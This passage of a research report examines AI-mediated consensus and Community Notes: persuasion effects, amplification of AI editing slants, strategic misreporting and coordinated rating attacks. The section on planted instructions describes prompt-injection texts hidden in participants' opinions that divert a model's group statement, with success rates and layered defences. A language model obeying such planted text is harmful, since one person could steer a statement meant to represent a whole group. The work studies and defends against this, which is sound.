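| Read the winning statement, falsely labelled as one person's opinion | 4.0 |
| Read the winning statement, labelled as a group statement | 5.5 |
| Read a random candidate from the same pool, labelled as a group statement | 4.5 |

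Reflection would account for 0.5 points, the arguments for about 1.5, the wording for 1.0 and the group label for 1.5. The difference between the last two rows is the effect of the search, which made the text 1.0 point more persuasive than an unselected draft. For this comparison to be fair, the winner and the random candidate should take about the same position on the issue. To measure pressure, the researcher could tell half the people in the fifth condition that the group will see their second rating. The researcher would need to explain the false label to participants afterwards.

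Detecting effects this small requires many readers. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study needs about 1,570 people per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference, and about 3,530 for a 1.0-point difference.

The researcher should also ask everyone again a month later. The Habermas Machine results can't show whether the shifts last, because Tessler and colleagues took the second rating in the same session. Röttger and colleagues' results have the same limit, because they compared ratings just before and after reading. Li and colleagues cite research finding that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but those were personal exchanges about factual claims, so the finding may not apply to a short statement about values. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people will accept a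 proposal in the long term if they never built trust with one another.

### When people pass on AI-altered text

A small push on opinion from one text matters more if people repeat what they read and AI alters it again. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, first showed that such pushes exist by asking nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. For example, when Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it made them more favourable towards every topic tested except atheism.

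They then modelled a social network in which AI edits everyone's posts. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and each person repeatedly updates theirs:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the neighbours' opinions as they appear after editing

opinion after editing = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The number λ measures how stubborn people are, ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls, and a lower m means a stronger pull. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts by

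long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose the average opinion is 0.5, the AI pulls towards 0.8, and m is 0.9. A single round of editing moves the average post by 0.03. With a stubbornness of 0.2, the long-run shift is 0.086, almost three times as large, because people adopt part of the slant and the AI then adds to it when they post again. With a stubbornness of 0.5, the shift is 0.027, so the network doesn't amplify the bias. Other simulations used a real Twitter network and measured AI slants, but simulated the users and their stubbornness. When 60 percent of users edited their posts with AI, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

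The amplification could apply on Habermolt, where agents read each other's opinions for weeks, or in a staged process where statements from small groups become the input for larger ones. It doesn't apply to a group that reads only one chosen statement. Selecting statements for approval across groups protects only against a slant that at least one group notices.

The persuasion result applies only partly to chosen statements. Röttger and colleagues tested paragraphs that argued for one person's opinion, and a compromise may persuade less because it concedes points to both sides. But a group label or a win in a contest for approval could make a chosen statement more persuasive, and the paragraphs they tested had neither.

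### Deliberation or undisclosed influence

People deliberate in large part so that they can change their minds after considering other people's reasons. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* points out that rewarding AI for leaving views unchanged could prevent people from changing their minds even when they want to. The article introduces DeliberationBench, a method for judging AI influence by comparing it with what happens in deliberative polls.

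By that standard, convergence on every question would be suspicious. Goyal and colleagues found that people who had deliberated moved further apart on 28 of 71 questions in the first poll and 4 of 44 in the second. They also changed their order on the opinion scale more than people who answered the questions twice without deliberating. If three people at 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale move to 3, 5 and 7, they may just be drifting towards the middle. If the person at 2 ends up above the person at 5, at least one of them has probably reconsidered. The group agreement measure counts only how many people are on each side, so it can't show which of these happened in the Habermas Machine groups.

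Critics have a stronger argument about control. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes Cohen and Kugelberg's point that different settings would select different statements. If reading the winning statement changes people's opinions, whoever chooses the settings has some influence over how those opinions change. Readers who know that an algorithm wrote a text may not know that a program picked it from many drafts because it was likely to win approval.

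The modest convergence looks more like a benefit than a harm in a small group whose members supply the opinions, criticize the draft and vote on the result. The case for calling it a benefit is much weaker when a council shows the finished statement to thousands of residents who had no part in it. Those residents should at least learn how the program selected the statement and how much it changed the opinions of the people who tested it.

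An operator can also make the search penalize distortion. Röttger and colleagues generated several AI versions of a writer's opinion and selected the one whose stance was predicted to appear closest to that of the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration of the writer's stance from 7.4 points to 3.4, while instructing the model to preserve the stance made no significant difference. The selected texts also seemed less clear and confident, and writers preferred the AI version in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. An operator who selects for closeness to the writer's stance should expect lower approval ratings.

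## Misreported opinions and coordinated ratings

The search depends on what people report about their own views, and a participant who understands the system can sometimes get a better result by reporting something false. There are three points at which to try this:

- before the model writes anything, by exaggerating an opinion or planting instructions to the model in it
- during rating, by giving false ratings, which train the predictor and on X also determine a note's status
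- in the final human vote, by ranking the finalists dishonestly

In the Habermas Machine, one dishonest opinion can affect every candidate the writing model produces, but in the predictor it distorts only that person's simulated ballot. False ratings on X can do more lasting damage because ClaimOpinion and CN Grok learn from past results. If a group keeps blocking one kind of accurate note, these systems could also learn to avoid such notes.

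### How exaggeration moves the result

Suppose five people discuss cycle lanes, and their real positions are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 on a line from 0 (no new lanes) to 10 (a lane on every street). The pool contains one statement for each whole number, and the program picks the statement closest to the average reported position. If everyone is honest, the average is 4 and statement 4 wins. If the member at 7 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 4.6 and statement 5 wins, which this member prefers to statement 4.

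The others can do the same. The members at 1 and 3 then report 0, the members at 5 and 7 report 10, and the member at 4 has to claim a position near 0 to keep the result at 4. Statement 4 wins again, but the program now has five extreme reports instead of five fairly moderate ones. A writing model that needs people's real views to find a compromise would learn little about those views from these reports.

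Using the median, the middle report, removes the reason to exaggerate. The median is 4 whether the last member reports 7 or 10. That member can move it only by reporting below 4, which makes the result worse for them. Dietrich and List (2026) also give a democratic argument for the median in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. With an odd number of people, it is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low.

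A drawback of the median is that it ignores how far people are from the middle, so someone who honestly holds position 10 has no more influence than someone at 5. It also doesn't protect against invented participants. If the member at 7 adds two fake accounts that report 10, the median rises from 4 to 5.

### Why text is harder to protect

Moulin, the economist behind the proportional veto core, showed in 1980 that nobody can gain by lying under a median rule if all positions lie on one line and everyone prefers results closer to their own position. A statement usually makes several connected points, and deciding each point separately can produce nonsense. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts judge three claims about the year 2050:

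| | Greenhouse gases will exceed 650 ppm | If they do, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free | The Arctic Ocean will be ice-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert's positions are consistent, but a statement combining the majority positions would contradict itself. The same problem occurs with medians of linked numbers, such as productivity, employment and national income.

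Voting on whole texts avoids such contradictions, but no voting rule completely removes the incentive to lie. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order, every rule without a random element either lets one fixed voter decide everything or sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot. The Schulze method is no exception. Take seven people who vote on three finalists:

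| Number of people | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 2 | C, B, A |

B beats A by 4 to 3 and C by 5 to 2, so B wins. If A's three supporters falsely rank B last, C beats B by 5 to 2 and A beats C by 5 to 2, while B still beats A by 4 to 3. These results form a cycle in which B's win over A is the narrowest, so A wins. But A's supporters need to know how the others will vote. If B's two supporters actually prefer C to A, the same false ranking elects C, which A's supporters like least. Habermas Machine participants would find this hard to plan because they have no contact during a session.

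*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in models trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs. It shows that people can gain by lying under two existing methods, one that maximizes average satisfaction and one that maximizes the worst-off person's satisfaction. Under the averaging method, one dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, for example by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

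They also prove that, with k people, any method that completely removes the incentive to lie achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. The proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result that such a method must either follow one person's preferences or always choose between the same two options.

As a compromise, they estimate each person's preferences, take the median separately for each feature, and choose cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. People can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each person makes more comparisons. This guarantee requires that satisfaction be a weighted sum of known features and that the system can vary these features independently. Text often breaks the second condition, since a statement can't credibly promise lower taxes, higher spending and a smaller deficit together, even if each has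 majority support.

The method also needs a lot of data. When the number of people doubles, each person has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep one of the method's two error terms from growing. DeepMind's participants each ranked only a few sets of four statements.

### How many dishonest raters can block a note

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. Because they generated the notes, they knew which ones deserved to be shown. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. The number of ratings per note and per rater followed the real data from June 2025. Notes varied in helpfulness and political lean, and raters varied in leniency and viewpoint.

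The researchers then chose some raters at random and made them dishonest. These raters behaved normally except on helpful notes that leaned towards one side, where they swapped their chances of rating a note Helpful and Not Helpful. Once they made up about 20 percent of raters and did this about 80 percent of the time, the algorithm published none of the targeted helpful notes. It was as likely as before to publish notes that leaned the other way.

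With an overall mean of 0.4 and raters of average leniency, a note that everyone marks Helpful has an intercept of 0.6 before the penalty. If a fifth of the raters mark it Not Helpful instead, the intercept falls to 0.4, the threshold for Helpful status. The penalty or a few honest objections are then enough to block the note.

The algorithm's correction for viewpoint helps only a little. Suppose the two camps are equally large, with rater factors of −1 and +1, and all the dishonest raters belong to the right. The midpoint between the camps' average ratings is still 0.8, so the intercept is again 0.4. If the dishonest raters' voting record gives them a more extreme factor of +2, the intercept from a straight-line fit rises to about 0.45, and the note may survive.

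In other versions of the simulation, 5 to 19 percent of raters could block 90 percent of the targeted helpful notes. The algorithm was most robust when raters were not polarized and rated notes regardless of their lean. Even with only honest raters, it failed to publish 30 to 40 percent of the helpful notes in the baseline simulation. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3 percent, so sparse ratings are probably a large part of the problem.

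Community Notes filters out raters who disagree with the verdicts too often. This filter caught most dishonest raters while they were rare. Above the critical share, dishonest raters influenced the verdicts so much that their own ratings began to look accurate. In the coordinated attack, most of the people the filter removed were honest, and switching it off hardly changed the results.

### From the simulation to the live system

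The simulation uses X's real scoring code, but several of its assumptions make an attack look easier than it is. Its dishonest raters know exactly which notes are helpful and don't have to meet the entry requirements. On X, a new contributor needs a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent rule violations. X had about 1.15 million raters in the June 2025 data, so a fifth of them would be around 230,000 accounts.

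A real attacker has an important advantage over the simulated one, though, because people on X choose which notes to rate, while the simulation distributes ratings at random. In Li and Bakker's field test, the median human note received 51 ratings, so ten accounts could provide about a fifth of the ratings on such a note. The filter might still remove these accounts if they did this often and the notes' outcomes went against their ratings.

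In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) ran the published code on 184 million real ratings to test how much a few raters affect the results. About 20 percent of raters gave about 80 percent of the ratings. In the part of the data where they could estimate political leanings, the most active raters were also the most polarized. When they removed the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes (about 3 percent) lost that status.

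The ten people's large influence isn't evidence that they did anything wrong, because removing ratings can push a note below the threshold even when the ratings were honest and accurate. To separate their influence from the effect of having less data, the researchers would need to compare removing the ten people's ratings with removing the same number at random. The researchers also switched off a rule that normally fixes a note's status after 14 days, so the live system would be more stable than their results suggest. They acknowledge that they can't reproduce all of its constraints.

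Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes an apparent case of coordination by five accounts that tried to remove corrections from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts during the 2024 UK election. They regularly proposed notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes with identical wording, and voted against 97 percent of the corrective notes on the same posts. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

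An unusually high proportion of the notes that the five accounts opposed lost Helpful status. This fits the idea that a small group can have an effect, but notes about a party leader in an election campaign also attract many honest opponents, so the five accounts may not have caused the change. Some notes they opposed kept Helpful status, and some of their objections were correct. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts.

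### Instructions planted in an opinion

Instructions to a language model and participants' opinions are both ordinary text. If the writing model treats part of an opinion as an instruction, one person can control the group's statement without persuading anyone.

Gudiño-Rosero tested this with public policy questions and opinions from DeepMind's UK experiments. He replaced one opinion in each group with a text meant to divert the statement, had several small language models write a single draft, and checked whether the draft's position changed between agreement, disagreement and ambiguity. He counted only cases where the draft written without an attack matched the group's majority.

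Evenly divided groups were the easiest to manipulate. Planted texts in favour of a proposal turned 79 percent of ambiguous statements into agreement, but only 58 percent of statements that had originally opposed it. Texts that worked like commands were more effective than emotional appeals or false evidence. The models' main weakness is therefore that they don't reliably separate a participant's contribution from the operator's instructions.

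He then added three defences, one after another, to a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Defence | Statements whose position changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A reasoning model removes suspicious opinions | 47.7% |
| It also receives each opinion as a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| It is also trained to count the positions before writing | 20.2% |

The filter in the second row flagged 99.3 percent of the planted texts and none of the genuine opinions, so the writing model probably caused most of the remaining changes. Small models are bad at working out a majority from several texts, which would also explain why training this one to count helped so much.

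The complete defence changed the position of about 15 percent of statements when there was no attack, so it has a drawback even for honest groups. Reducing opinions to lists can also lose nuance that a compromise needs. The training teaches the model to follow the majority, which is a questionable goal for a statement that the minority should also find acceptable.

These tests did not include a search among many candidates or a final vote. Both could help, since a diverted statement should get low predicted and real approval from the other participants. But if the planted text has affected every draft, there is no good alternative to choose. Attackers can also study any published filter and write texts that get past it.

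### When honest people look inconsistent

Data from Polis suggests that an operator who tried to detect false opinions by comparing what people submit with how they have voted would suspect many honest people. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations. Polis automatically records participants as agreeing with the statements they submit, so they never vote on their own statements.

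Gelauff predicted how authors would have voted on their own statements, using their earlier votes and other people's votes on the same statements. He could do this for 6,980 statements. For 1,289 of them, or 18.5 percent, he predicted that the author would disagree with their own statement.

Some authors may have submitted views they didn't hold, perhaps to see how others would react, but many of the mismatches are probably prediction errors. On average, authors' predicted support for their own statement was only 0.078 higher than for the next one they voted on, so the predictions contain some information but not much.

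Suppose 2 percent of submissions are dishonest, and a check catches all of them but also flags 18.5 percent of the honest ones. Only about one in ten flagged submissions would be dishonest. An operator could reasonably respond to a flag by asking people whether the submission reflects their view, but not by deleting it. The automatic votes are easier to fix, because the operator can leave them out or ask authors to vote.

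### What defences cost honest participants

Identity checks make it harder for one person to appear as many. Polis prioritizes easy access and recognizes people mainly by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it can count as a new participant. Gelauff excluded two conversations because he doubted the integrity of their votes. Requiring a login or a verified phone number would help, but it would deter people who worry about being identified and exclude people without a suitable phone or account. Identity checks also can't stop real people from lying or established accounts from working together.

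Filtering raters by reputation creates no barrier for newcomers, but it can penalize honest raters who often disagree with the eventual verdict, because they look much like dishonest ones. Truong and colleagues suggest looking specifically for raters who undervalue published notes. This would better match the attack they simulated, though it would also affect honest raters with high standards.

Nudo and colleagues propose limiting how much any one person can rate, or giving very active raters less weight. Either change would hurt the most committed volunteers and everyone waiting for a note. If a limit halved the ratings from the most active fifth of raters, Community Notes would lose about 40 percent of all its ratings, and most notes already fail to get a verdict. A limit for each post or author would lose fewer ratings and still make it harder for a small group to protect one politician.

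Selecting raters at random prevents attackers from choosing what they rate. If 5 percent of all raters are working together and an operator draws 50 people at random, the chance that at least ten of them belong to the group is about 1 in 6,000. When people choose what to rate, ten members of the group can all rate the same item. Random selection also takes that choice away from honest raters, who may have to judge subjects they know little about. Waiting for the selected raters to respond would also delay notes, which took an average of 26 hours to appear between 2021 and early 2025.

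For consensus statements, fresh raters can supplement the group's own vote but not replace it. If the group favors a statement but fresh raters from one side rate it poorly, the operator should review the original opinions before publishing it.
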